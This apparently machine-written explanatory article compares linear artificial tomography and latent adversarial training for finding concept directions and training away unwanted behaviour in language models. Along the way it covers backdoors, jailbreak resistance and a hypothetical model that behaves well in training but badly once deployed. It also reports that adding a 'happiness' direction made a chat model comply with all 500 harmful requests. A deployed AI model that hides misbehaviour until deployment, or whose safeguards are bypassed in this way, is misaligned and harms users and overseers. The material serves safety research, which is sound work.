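# Latent adversarial training, linear artificial tomography and concept directions in paired and unpaired data

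## Two methods called LAT, and what a concept direction is

Latent adversarial training and linear artificial tomography are both abbreviated LAT, and both work on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Latent adversarial training takes a model and examples of how it should behave, and produces a changed model. An optimisation procedure, called the adversary, searches for small changes to the activations that bring out bad behaviour. Training then adjusts the model's weights until it behaves well despite those changes. Linear artificial tomography, or tomography for short, does not change the weights. It takes a model and a set of inputs that vary in some concept, such as honesty, and produces one vector, the direction in which the activations for those inputs differ most.

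The known results for "LAT" on paired and unpaired data come from a benchmark of linear artificial tomography and other methods. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen ways of extracting concept directions from image models, and used "LAT" to mean tomography. The models stayed frozen and no adversary attacked their activations, so the comparison is not evidence for or against latent adversarial training.

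The adversarial sense of LAT is older. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), a paper on vision models, used it four years before Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used LAT for tomography in *Representation Engineering*. Both senses are still in use. LAT means tomography in the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) and in *L2V-CoT* (2025), a paper on the transfer of step-by-step reasoning. It means latent adversarial training in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) and in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026). Phillip Guo co-wrote both the tomography paper and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which developed a targeted form of the adversarial method. Readers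 can usually tell which method a paper means from the surrounding vocabulary. A stimulus template and a principal component indicate tomography, while a perturbation δ with a limit on its size indicates adversarial training.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. That vector is the token's activation at a given layer; papers also call it a latent or hidden representation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the work of one layer as two additions. If h is the activation that enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

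h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from other token positions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it, so the activation at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers have added since. This running sum is the residual stream.

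The additive form matters for both methods because adding a vector to the residual stream by hand is the same operation the network's own components perform, and later layers process the result like any other activation. Sheshadri and colleagues let their adversary add perturbations to the residual stream at the prompt's token positions. Zou and colleagues by default record the activation at the last token, just before the model begins its answer. Image models can be simpler to work with. Those in SwordBench compress a whole picture into a single vector at the final layer, so there is no need to choose which token or layer to edit.

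### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable across contexts. "A dog" and "words of praise" are both concepts, but a network may also use concepts that people have no name for. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If so, a vector v of length one can represent the concept, and the dot product v·h measures how strongly the activation h expresses it. Vision researchers usually call such a vector a concept activation vector.

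*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 2013 observation that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Subtraction cancels what king and queen have in common, including royalty, and leaves something like gender. Tomography depends on the same cancellation.

The hypothesis is popular, but how far it holds is less clear. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset. The choice of feature mattered, for example, in a network that had learned the board game Othello. A linear classifier trained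 on its activations could tell black stones from white only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, although colour had seemed the natural concept to look for. There was a direction for whose stone it was, and a linear classifier could tell the player's own stones from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy.

The same survey separates the claim that a linear rule can read a concept from the activations from the claim that the network uses the corresponding direction to produce its output. A direction may predict a concept very well while the output depends on something else, and only an intervention (changing the activation and observing the effect on the output) can tell these cases apart. Adding or removing the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests, can make the model refuse more or less. Barez and colleagues point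 out that even this does not make it the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one.

Some features do not fit on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and do the same with the months. They call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift of the space splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two that never occur together. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked at the stretches between neighbouring days and found almost nothing there. Their results suggest that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a ring rather than points on a continuous circle. In either case the ring needs two dimensions, because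 projecting it onto any one line puts days from opposite sides close together. A method that always returns one vector will return one for weekdays too, and the vector itself won't show that one direction is not enough.

### Finding, erasing and adding a direction

Three operations recur in this literature, and two-dimensional vectors can illustrate them. Suppose the concept is a watermark. Two images with it have the activations (5, 5) and (7, 1), and two without it have (1, −2) and (5, 0).

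The difference in means is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The averages are (6, 3) and (3, −1), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot products v·h are 7 and 5 for the watermarked images and −1 and 3 for the clean ones, so the direction separates the two groups in this toy case. Tomography starts from differences between individual activations and takes their first principal component, the direction along which they spread out most. *Dialz*, a software toolkit by Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), offers the two calculations as alternative settings on the same data.

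Projection erases a direction by replacing h with h − (v·h)v. For the watermarked activation (5, 5), the dot product is 7 and 7v is (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6), with no component along v. But the formula applies to every input, so it also changes the clean activation (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4). Clean images in this example average 1 along v, and projection sets that component to 0 for all of them. Erasing a concept therefore doesn't quite restore the activation the network would have had without it, and it can disturb inputs that never contained the concept.

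Steering by addition replaces h with h + αv, where α is a number we choose. With α = 5, the clean activation (5, 0) becomes (8, 4), and its dot product with v rises from 3 to 8. With α = −5, the watermarked activation (5, 5) becomes (2, 1), and its dot product with v falls from 7 to 2. Too large an α can damage the model's general performance, and the best value differs from task to task. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose projection for their benchmark largely because it has no α to tune. They also describe projection as steering, which is reasonable because the term, used broadly, covers any edit to activations at run time that changes behaviour without retraining.

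The adversary in latent adversarial training also adds a vector, so h + δ looks just like the steering formula, but the vector is chosen and used differently. The procedure computes a new δ for each training example and limits its length (to 6.0 in the implementation that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes). It doesn't require δ to represent a concept, or the vectors for different examples to be similar. Adding δ makes the model's task harder during training, and δ isn't used when the finished model runs.

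### What "paired" can mean

Papers use the word "pair" for three different arrangements of data, and much of the confusion over LAT comes from this.

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that are identical except that one contains the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues make such pairs by laying a transparent text watermark over a photograph and keeping the original. Siddique and colleagues make something close to a counterfactual pair in text, using identically worded prompts except that one tells a model to act as if it were extremely "filled with love" and the other "filled with hate". Subtracting one input's activations from the other's should mostly cancel whatever the two inputs share.

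Paired completions are two answers to the same prompt, so the contrast is between outputs rather than inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues pair each harmful request, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, with one completion that refuses and another that complies. The refusal is what the model should learn to produce. In a targeted attack, the adversary tries to make the model produce the compliant answer instead. An untargeted attack only pushes the model away from the good answer, so it doesn't need the bad one. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used untargeted attacks in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, with no examples of inputs that trigger the failure they wanted to prevent.

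Random pairing matches an example that has the concept with an unrelated example that lacks it. In a collection of face photographs, a smiling man might be paired with a woman who isn't smiling. The difference between the activations for the two photographs then reflects the smile, but also sex, age, hair, lighting and anything else that differs between them. In tomography, "unpaired data" means examples matched at random in this way, although the algorithm still receives them two at a time.

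Random pairs can be drawn with or without labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues use labels to ensure that exactly one member of each pair has the concept. In the original method, Zou and colleagues draw pairs without labels by default, so both members may have the concept, or neither may. A result about one kind of pairing may not hold for the other.

Whether LAT needs paired data is therefore two separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. For tomography, the question is whether the two inputs must match in everything but the concept. For latent adversarial training, it is whether each good answer must be paired with a bad one.

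### Three views of the problem

Researchers have tried to find and remove unwanted concepts or behaviours in networks in three main ways. Tomography is based on the view that one can find a concept's direction by contrasting activations, then add or erase that direction while the model runs. Latent adversarial training is based on the view that one must attack a behaviour and train it away, because ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress a capability without removing it. A third approach, between these two, sets up an adversarial game over directions, in which one player chooses what to project out and the other looks for a linear classifier that can still recover the concept from what is left.

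The views differ on whether a small number of directions captures enough of a concept for erasing them to matter. If a linear classifier fails after erasure, that shows only that linear rules no longer recover the concept. Training against perturbations does not require assuming a linear representation. The views also differ on where to make the repair. An edit to activations is easy to undo and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas training changes the weights and may change much else besides the target. The data they require also differ: inputs that vary in the concept, labels from which a classifier can learn, or examples of the answers a model should and should not give.

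## The view that a concept can be read off by contrasting activations

Zou and colleagues modelled linear artificial tomography on brain imaging. A neuroscientist can look for activity related to fear by comparing recordings made while a subject sees frightening and neutral pictures, without tracing how one neuron drives the next. Much research on language models' internals tries to trace such circuits, which takes a lot of manual work and has worked best for simple mechanisms. Zou and colleagues instead start with a concept such as honesty and look for a pattern across a whole layer that varies with it. They call this representation reading, and they call it representation control when they use the pattern to alter outputs.

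This approach is attractive because it needs little data. In experiments, as few as ten examples could give a direction that identified true answers more accurately than the model's own answers did. Adding or subtracting such directions could also change what a model wrote, but this is a separate finding with less extensive evidence.

### Choosing stimuli, tokens and layers

The experimenter first puts each input, or stimulus, into a template that asks about the concept. To study truthfulness, Zou and colleagues give the model a question and an answer, tell it to consider how truthful the answer is, and end the prompt with the unfinished sentence "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". When they left the template out of an experiment on how pleasant various scenarios were, accuracy dropped sharply.

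"Representation Engineering" treats things a model does, such as lying, a little differently from concepts and calls them functions. The model processes the same text under two instructions. In the honesty experiment, the text is a true statement about the world. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest person.

For a concept, recording activations at the token for the concept word can be safer than recording at the last token, which is the default. Zou and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions, by including a user's guess at the answer in the prompt. The accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 53.9 to 37.9 per cent with last-token activations, but only from 52.4 to 51.8 per cent with activations from the middle of the word "truthfulness".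 For a function such as honesty, they record at every token of the response, since the model has to be honest or dishonest throughout.

Each layer gives its own direction. To decide which layer to use, Zou and colleagues compare accuracies on a small set of labelled examples.

### The first principal component

The experimenter now has a collection of activations, arranges them in pairs and subtracts one member of each pair from the other. Zou and colleagues typically use between 5 and 128 pairs, matched at random by default, and scale each difference to length one. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the vectors formed a cigar-shaped cloud of points, the first principal component would be the long axis of the cigar. For differences d₁, …, dₙ, it is the unit vector w that maximises

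(w·d₁)² + (w·d₂)² + … + (w·dₙ)²

Usually one first subtracts the average difference from every dᵢ, so the sum measures spread around the average. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, but tomography keeps only the first component.

The method works only if the stimuli and the template make the concept the largest source of variation in the differences, because nothing in this formula refers to honesty or any other concept.

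In the earlier watermark example, the first principal component depends on whether we subtract the average difference. Suppose we pair the watermarked activation (5, 5) with the clean one (1, −2), and (7, 1) with (5, 0). The differences are (4, 7) and (2, 1). If we don't subtract their average, the first component is about (0.53, 0.85), close to the difference-in-means direction (0.6, 0.8). If we do subtract the average, (3, 4), we are left with (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the first component is about (0.32, 0.95). This is the direction in which the two differences vary, because the subtraction removed what they had in common, which was the part we wanted.

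Reversing one of the differences solves the problem. The differences are then (4, 7) and (−2, −1), and subtracting their average, (1, 3), leaves (3, 4) and (−3, −4). The first principal component is exactly (0.6, 0.8). This is presumably why Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference when they extract a function. Random pairing has much the same effect, because the member with the concept comes first in some pairs and second in others.

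The formula squares each dot product, so w and −w score equally well. The calculation can find an axis between honesty and dishonesty, but it can't show which end is honesty. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the sign that gives the right answers.

### Later versions, and the role of labels

Later implementations prepare the differences in other ways, so the name doesn't refer to one exact calculation. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) pair an example that has the concept with one that lacks it and give each difference a random sign. Siddique and colleagues always subtract the negative example from the positive one, without rescaling the differences. The fixed sign does no harm because their formula doesn't subtract the average.

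The steering software EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) offers a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members. Each pair then contributes half its difference twice, with opposite signs, so the average is zero. The software then reverses the resulting vector if the negative examples score higher on it than the positive ones.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, stays closer to the original default. It uses random pairs and scales their differences to length one, which gives every pair equal weight. In the watermark example without averaging, this scaling would change the component from (0.53, 0.85) to (0.73, 0.69), because the longer difference would no longer dominate.

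Zou and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised, meaning that it needs no labels. This is true of the default calculation of the axis, but not of the choice of sign and layer. The claim is weaker for functions, because the experimenter knows which activations came from the honest prompt, so the instructions largely serve as labels. In some experiments, they did not pair examples at random. They matched harmful requests with harmless ones to strengthen the signal, and for the concept of power they used labelled rankings to form pairs, which gave more general directions. In their experience, pairs that differ only in the concept can give better results, though random pairs often suffice.

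### What the direction predicts

On multiple-choice questions, the method scores each candidate answer by the dot product of its activations with the direction, then picks the answer with the highest score. Zou and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat models, and compared it with two methods that use the model's output. The standard method picks the answer the model assigns the highest probability. The other asks the model to rate in words how truthful each answer is.

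| Model size (parameters) | Standard test | Asking for ratings | Tomography, science questions | Tomography, TruthfulQA's sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6% | 54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9% | 69.8% |

The science questions are the more impressive source because a direction found from fifty examples in a school-science test also worked on questions about popular misconceptions. The method had therefore found something more general than the format of its stimuli. However, the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with this direction than when asked for ratings, and its accuracy with the direction had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across 15 trials.

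Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models have better internal representations of truth and often give answers that conflict with them, which they call dishonesty. The evidence supports the claim about representations better than the claim about dishonesty. Calling a false answer dishonest assumes, at least roughly, that the model was using its representation of truth when it gave the answer, but the model might not have been using a direction that separates true from false answers.

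Zou and colleagues also compared tomography on five question-answering tests with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes some worked examples. Both methods used the same number of examples. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2, tomography scored higher on all five tests, by 0.8 to 10.8 percentage points, although prompting did better in some individual cases. On six tasks with another language model, tomography averaged 82 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for an earlier unsupervised method, which looks for a direction that treats a statement and its negation consistently. A small fraction of runs did much worse than the average, which the researchers attributed to samples in which the first component had captured some superficial feature.

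The honesty direction distinguished held-out examples of the honest instruction from those of the dishonest one more than 90 per cent of the time. Zou and colleagues turned it into a lie detector by adding up scores over the middle 20 layers at each token. The detector responded to some lies and made-up facts, but it also responded when a model was only discussing the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. These false alarms suggest that a direction may track a topic rather than an intention.

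Harmfulness gave a clearer result. In the chat model Vicuna-13B, a direction derived from 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests separated new harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when Zou and colleagues added a string of text that made the model comply with most harmful requests. The attack changed the model's behaviour, but the harmfulness of a request could still be read linearly from the model's activations.

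Later comparisons with methods that use labels have been less favorable to tomography. Wu and colleagues tested how well each method detected 500 concepts in Google's Gemma-2 models. They measured how often a passage with the concept scored higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Tomography averaged 0.712, and the difference in means averaged 0.942. The concepts came from automatically generated lists that lean towards particular words, so the gap may be smaller for broad traits such as honesty. Tomography's results did not differ significantly when the pairs were drawn only from examples that contained the concept, which suggests that the contrast between presence and absence contributed little.

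Beaglehole and colleagues used positive-negative pairs, and tomography was still less accurate than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, at detecting made-up answers with Llama-3.1-8B (77.3 per cent against 92.8). But when they trained on question answering and tested on hallucinations in general, tomography scored 80.1 and logistic regression 71.0. This somewhat supports the idea that a less closely fitted direction generalises better, though their own non-linear method did better than either.

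### Why prediction is not enough

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction. A correlation experiment checks whether the direction predicts the concept. A manipulation experiment adds or subtracts the direction and looks for a change in behaviour, which would be evidence of a causal effect. A termination experiment removes the direction to test whether performance depends on it. A recovery experiment removes the concept completely, restores only the direction, and measures how much of the performance returns. They mostly ran correlation and manipulation experiments.

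Their study of utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, shows that a direction can predict a concept accurately yet barely affect what the model writes. They extracted directions from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B in five ways, then had the model continue 250 half-finished scenarios with each direction added or subtracted. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but editing along it had little or no effect on the continuations. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The first principal component did well on prediction, steering and removal, as did the difference in means, which uses labels and did best overall.

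A direction that predicts a concept well can be a poor direction for controlling it. Suppose, for example, that the activations of English sentences have first coordinate 0 and a second coordinate anywhere from 0 to 100, and that each sentence's Chinese translation lies at the same point plus (1, 10). The first coordinate tells the languages apart perfectly, but getting from a sentence to its translation means moving mostly along the second. Beaglehole and colleagues make the same geometrical point, and consider it an open question why directions that detect a concept so often steer it as well. In their experiments, a principal-component direction could steer a model from English into other languages, but didn't produce a single valid translation from Python into JavaScript. Zaigrajew and colleagues likewise found that classification scores in image models are a poor guide to an edit's side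 effects.

### Adding, subtracting and projecting

Zou and colleagues steer by addition, by projection and by a conditional edit, h + sign(v·h)v, which pushes each activation h further along the concept direction v, towards whichever side it is already on.

In one of their clearest results, they extracted a direction for memorised text by contrasting famous literary openings with imitations, then subtracted it while LLaMA-2-13B completed popular quotations. Exact matches fell from 89.3 to 37.9 per cent, while a random vector left them at 87.4. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B normally complied with none of 500 harmful requests, but it complied with all 500 after they added a direction for happiness.

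Under the attack on Vicuna-13B described above, the unedited model refused 16 per cent of harmful requests. Adding the harmfulness direction unconditionally raised this to 81 per cent, but the model then followed 86 per cent of harmless requests in ordinary prompts, down from 94. With the conditional edit, the model refused 83 per cent of harmful requests under attack and followed 88 per cent of harmless requests in ordinary prompts.

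The best-known control result, a gain of 18.1 points on TruthfulQA, matches the 13-billion-parameter model's rise from 35.9 to 54.0 per cent with what Zou and colleagues call a contrast vector, and doesn't come from tomography. The contrast vector method runs each input under a truthful and an untruthful instruction and adds the difference between the resulting activations, so the vector changes with the input and the model needs over three times as much computation. The fixed tomography direction raised the same model's score to 42.4 per cent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 31.0 to 34.1 per cent with the tomography direction and to 47.9 per cent with the contrast vector.

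Fixed directions have done better in some later work. Xu and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.55 to 62.67 per cent with a principal-component direction, and to 56.79 per cent with the difference in means. On a smaller model, the difference in means did slightly better. Siddique and colleagues reduced the average stereotype rating of a model's answers to prompts about race from 7.1 to 2.2 out of 10 by steering it, whereas asking the model to be fair reduced the rating only to 5.0. However, in the steered answer they print, the model refuses to write the requested story, so refusals may account for part of the improvement.

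### The case against changing the weights

Supporters of these methods see advantages over training. Extracting a direction takes few examples, and users can vary the strength of the edit. The same direction can also be used to monitor the model as it produces output, a use Zou and colleagues emphasise. Xu and colleagues add that fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model lose abilities.

Siddique and colleagues worry that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its safety examples without changing much internally. In an example from Zou and colleagues, LLaMA-2-Chat tended to avoid questions that invited social bias, but could give a biased reply when asked to answer as succinctly as possible. Subtracting a bias direction still worked under such rewording. They suggest that the edit acts closer to the source of the bias. This is plausible, but the edit could also survive rewording because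 it is applied to every prompt.

The practical case for editing activations is weaker than the argument from compute suggests, because an edit has to run every time the model does. In Xu and colleagues' efficient implementation, steering every layer reduced the speed of batch processing by 6.5 to 12.3 per cent. Contrast vectors need much more computation, so Zou and colleagues trained small additions to the weights that reproduce the vectors' effect. With these additions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 47.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, more than it did with the fixed direction.

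Wu and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning and prompting, rating each output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. Steering averaged 0.127 with tomography and 0.239 with the difference in means. Fine-tuning with small additions to the weights scored 0.615, and prompting scored 0.894.

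## The view that a behaviour must be attacked and trained away

Fine-tuning scored higher than steering in the AxBench comparison, but retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it loses an unwanted behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite work in which pruning a language model's weights, or fine-tuning it on a few examples, brought back seemingly dormant capabilities. If fine-tuning only suppresses a behaviour, developers need to find the conditions that bring it out and train the model to behave well under them.

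Adversarial training attacks a behaviour by searching for inputs that make the model fail. But there are too many possible inputs to search them all, and some failures depend on inputs that nobody would think of or be able to produce. Latent adversarial training searches the model's activations instead, in the hope that a small change to them can have the same effect as an input the search didn't find.

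### From relaxed adversarial training to the Surgeon

Some of the early interest in this idea came from worries about deception. A model might behave well in training because it detects that it is being trained, then behave badly once people use it. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Its trainers can't solve the problem, so ordinary adversarial training can't produce the input that would expose the misbehaviour.

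Relaxed adversarial training, which Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger discussed in posts from 2019, needs only general evidence that the model could fail badly, rather than an actual input that makes it fail. Jermyn proposed a concrete way to get such evidence, using two models called the Agent and the Surgeon. The Agent computes its activations and output from an input. The Surgeon then changes some of the activations to make the output as bad as possible, and training updates the Agent to do well despite the changes. In the cryptographic example, the Surgeon only has to find the place inside the Agent that records "solution seen" and switch it on, without solving the problem itself.

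The Surgeon can be a simple procedure that either follows the gradient or tries random changes and keeps the most damaging. Jermyn preferred a simple Surgeon because a complicated one might have goals of its own.

A Surgeon without limits always wins, because if the aim is a language model that never writes the word "kill", for example, it can push the last layer's activations towards that word. The Agent can learn nothing useful from this. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10 per cent of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. One reader pointed out that if "solution seen" is a single activation that has to become very large, a capped Surgeon can't switch it on directly. It would have to make small changes to the many activations that feed into it, and finding those could be as hard as solving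 the original problem. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Later implementations usually do this by limiting the length of the whole perturbation.

Another reader asked why the training wouldn't just make the Agent's activations harder for this particular Surgeon to manipulate. Jermyn agreed that it would create some pressure in that direction, but hoped that the result would be real robustness. The concern applies to every version of the method, because a low loss under attack may only mean that the attack is weak. Jermyn also thought that the method couldn't fix a model that was already robustly deceptive, so training would have to include the method from the start. The experiments described below begin with trained models, so they don't test that proposal.

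### The basic objective

Split the network into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into an activation f(x), and the second part, g, turns the activation into an output. Let y be the good output, and let L be the loss, a number that is high when the network's output is far from the one we want. For training examples numbered i, untargeted latent adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

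where θ stands for the weights of both parts and ε is the adversary's budget. The inner maximum is the adversary's search, and the outer minimum is the training. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form except that it perturbs the input, so the network computes g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)).

Some activations that the adversary can create don't correspond to any real input. This is partly deliberate, because it lets the adversary imitate inputs that the developers never found, but training may also spend effort on states that could never occur. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping each perturbed activation within the range of values in the current batch of examples. They want a model that copes with unfamiliar inputs, and aren't trying to defend against someone who can edit activations.

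The inner problem can't be solved exactly in a deep network, so implementations approximate it with projected gradient descent. Each step computes how the loss would change with each number in δ and moves δ a short way in the direction that increases the loss. If δ is then longer than ε, the step shrinks it back to length ε. Length usually means the Euclidean, or L2, norm. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that starts from a random δ and takes eight steps, each a fifth of ε long. The search finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Training then holds δ fixed while it updates the weights.

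### Testing it on failures the training never saw

Casper and colleagues tried the untargeted method on image classification, text classification and text generation. They first implanted backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a particular wrong response. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data, without the triggers, and compared three kinds of perturbation: adversarial changes to the input, adversarial changes to the activations, and random changes of the same size to the activations. They included the random changes to check whether the perturbations needed to be adversarial.

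For images, they used ResNet-50, a standard vision network, with eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a small pasted patch and four by a natural feature of the picture. They also tested the network on 18 kinds of attack that weren't used in training. Making a network more robust often lowers its accuracy on clean images, so they trained with many values of ε and plotted a curve of the best trade-offs. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training improved the area under this curve by 68 per cent more for both the unfamiliar attacks and the patch backdoors, and by 1.5 per cent more for the natural-feature backdoors. These figures compare improvements, so they don't give the share of attacks that failed. Ordinary adversarial training tended to make the network more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

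The results for text were weaker. Tokens are discrete, so a gradient can't move one slightly towards another, and the "input" attack instead changed the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. For a classifier that detects whether a passage describes someone being injured, latent adversarial training did only 1.1 per cent better against attacks written by people and 1.0 per cent better at removing backdoors.

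For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with eight backdoors, each triggered by a keyword. They then fine-tuned it only on desirable examples, from BeaverTails in one experiment and from an Anthropic dataset in another. With BeaverTails, latent adversarial training was better at making the model forget undesirable text, but attacks on the token vectors were better at removing the backdoors. With the Anthropic dataset, latent adversarial training was better at removing the backdoors. In some settings, all three kinds of perturbation made a backdoor stronger.

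The evidence for latent adversarial training is therefore good for the image network and mixed for language models. Casper and colleagues also chose which layer to perturb by trying several, which gave the method an extra setting to tune that the input attacks lacked. Early layers worked best in the transformers (the third of 24 in the injury classifier and the fourth of 32 in Llama). This somewhat weakens the usual argument for attacking activations, that networks represent concepts more abstractly in later layers. Early perturbations may help because they leave the network more layers in which to learn to correct them.

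He and colleagues later compared latent adversarial training with R2D2, a method that trains on adversarial text and needs more compute. They tested small classifiers built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the input. The table shows the share of attacks that changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Task | No defence | Latent adversarial training | R2D2 |
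|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 97% | 14% | 19% |
| Spam detection | 96% | 29% | 11% |
| Password matching | 92% | 88% | 4% |

The password task has inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, and the attack adds ten more. He and colleagues suggest that adding so much text relative to the prompt disturbs the model more than latent perturbations prepare it for. Whatever the reason, robustness to small changes in activations doesn't always carry over to changes in the text.

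### Aiming at a particular bad answer

Sheshadri and colleagues add a bad answer ỹ to each example, and their targeted adversary solves

min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

so it looks for the perturbation that makes the bad answer most likely. The training still rewards the good answer y under that perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted attacks to make models more resistant to jailbreaks, to remove backdoors and to remove unwanted knowledge.

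Some implementations use both answers on both sides. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, the adversary maximises, and the weights minimise,

L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The adversary pushes the model away from the good answer and towards the bad one, and the training does the reverse. If L is the negative log-probability of an answer, the model can keep lowering this objective forever by making the bad answer less likely, even once its probability is negligible. A common alternative for the term that discourages the bad answer is −log(1 − p), where p is the bad answer's probability, because this approaches zero as p does. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses the method to stop models leaking information, also ignores any token of the bad answer once its log-probability is below −5, a probability of about 0.7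 per cent.

That work perturbs four layers, at roughly 20, 45, 70 and 90 per cent of the model's depth. The choice of four follows Sheshadri and colleagues, who generally got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and chose four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ε. In their jailbreak experiments with Llama-2, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They found no principled way to set ε and tried a range of values in each experiment.

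The adversary perturbs only the prompt's tokens because its target answer differs from the model's. Both answers follow the same prompt, so a perturbation found with one can be used with the other. A perturbation at the fifth token of "Sure, here is how" would have no clear meaning at the fifth token of a refusal.

Training then alternates between attacks and weight updates. In the sparse autoencoder paper, each cycle uses 16 steps to find a perturbation and then makes four updates to a small set of added weights. The cycle repeats 500 times. To preserve ordinary abilities, most implementations also train on harmless conversations without perturbations, or penalise the model for departing from its original predictions on them. The method needs only a good and a bad answer, so it isn't limited to dangerous requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*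 (2026), the adversary pushes a model to agree with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire, and training teaches it to disagree.

### Is the perturbation a concept direction?

The targeted adversary starts a new search for each prompt, and each search returns one vector per token at each perturbed layer. For a 20-token prompt in a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers each, perturbing four layers gives 80 vectors, or 327,680 numbers. These vectors needn't resemble each other, so the adversary doesn't have to find a single direction for compliance or for whatever the bad answers have in common.

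There is a simple case in which every prompt would have the same perturbation. Suppose that g just computes a score w·h from the activation h, and that the model gives the good output when the score is positive. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. Within the budget ε, the change is most negative when δ points directly away from w:

δ = −εw/|w|

This lowers the score by ε|w|. The formula doesn't contain h, so every input that should get a positive score has the same worst perturbation. In a real network g isn't linear, so the gradient takes the place of w and varies across prompts and tokens.

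Even in the linear case, δ and the direction found by tomography describe different things. δ follows w, which describes what the later layers read from h, whereas tomography and the difference in means describe how h changes when the concept is present. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so the concept shifts h by (2, 0). Both methods would find the direction (1, 0). If w is (1, 1), however, the adversary pushes along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away.

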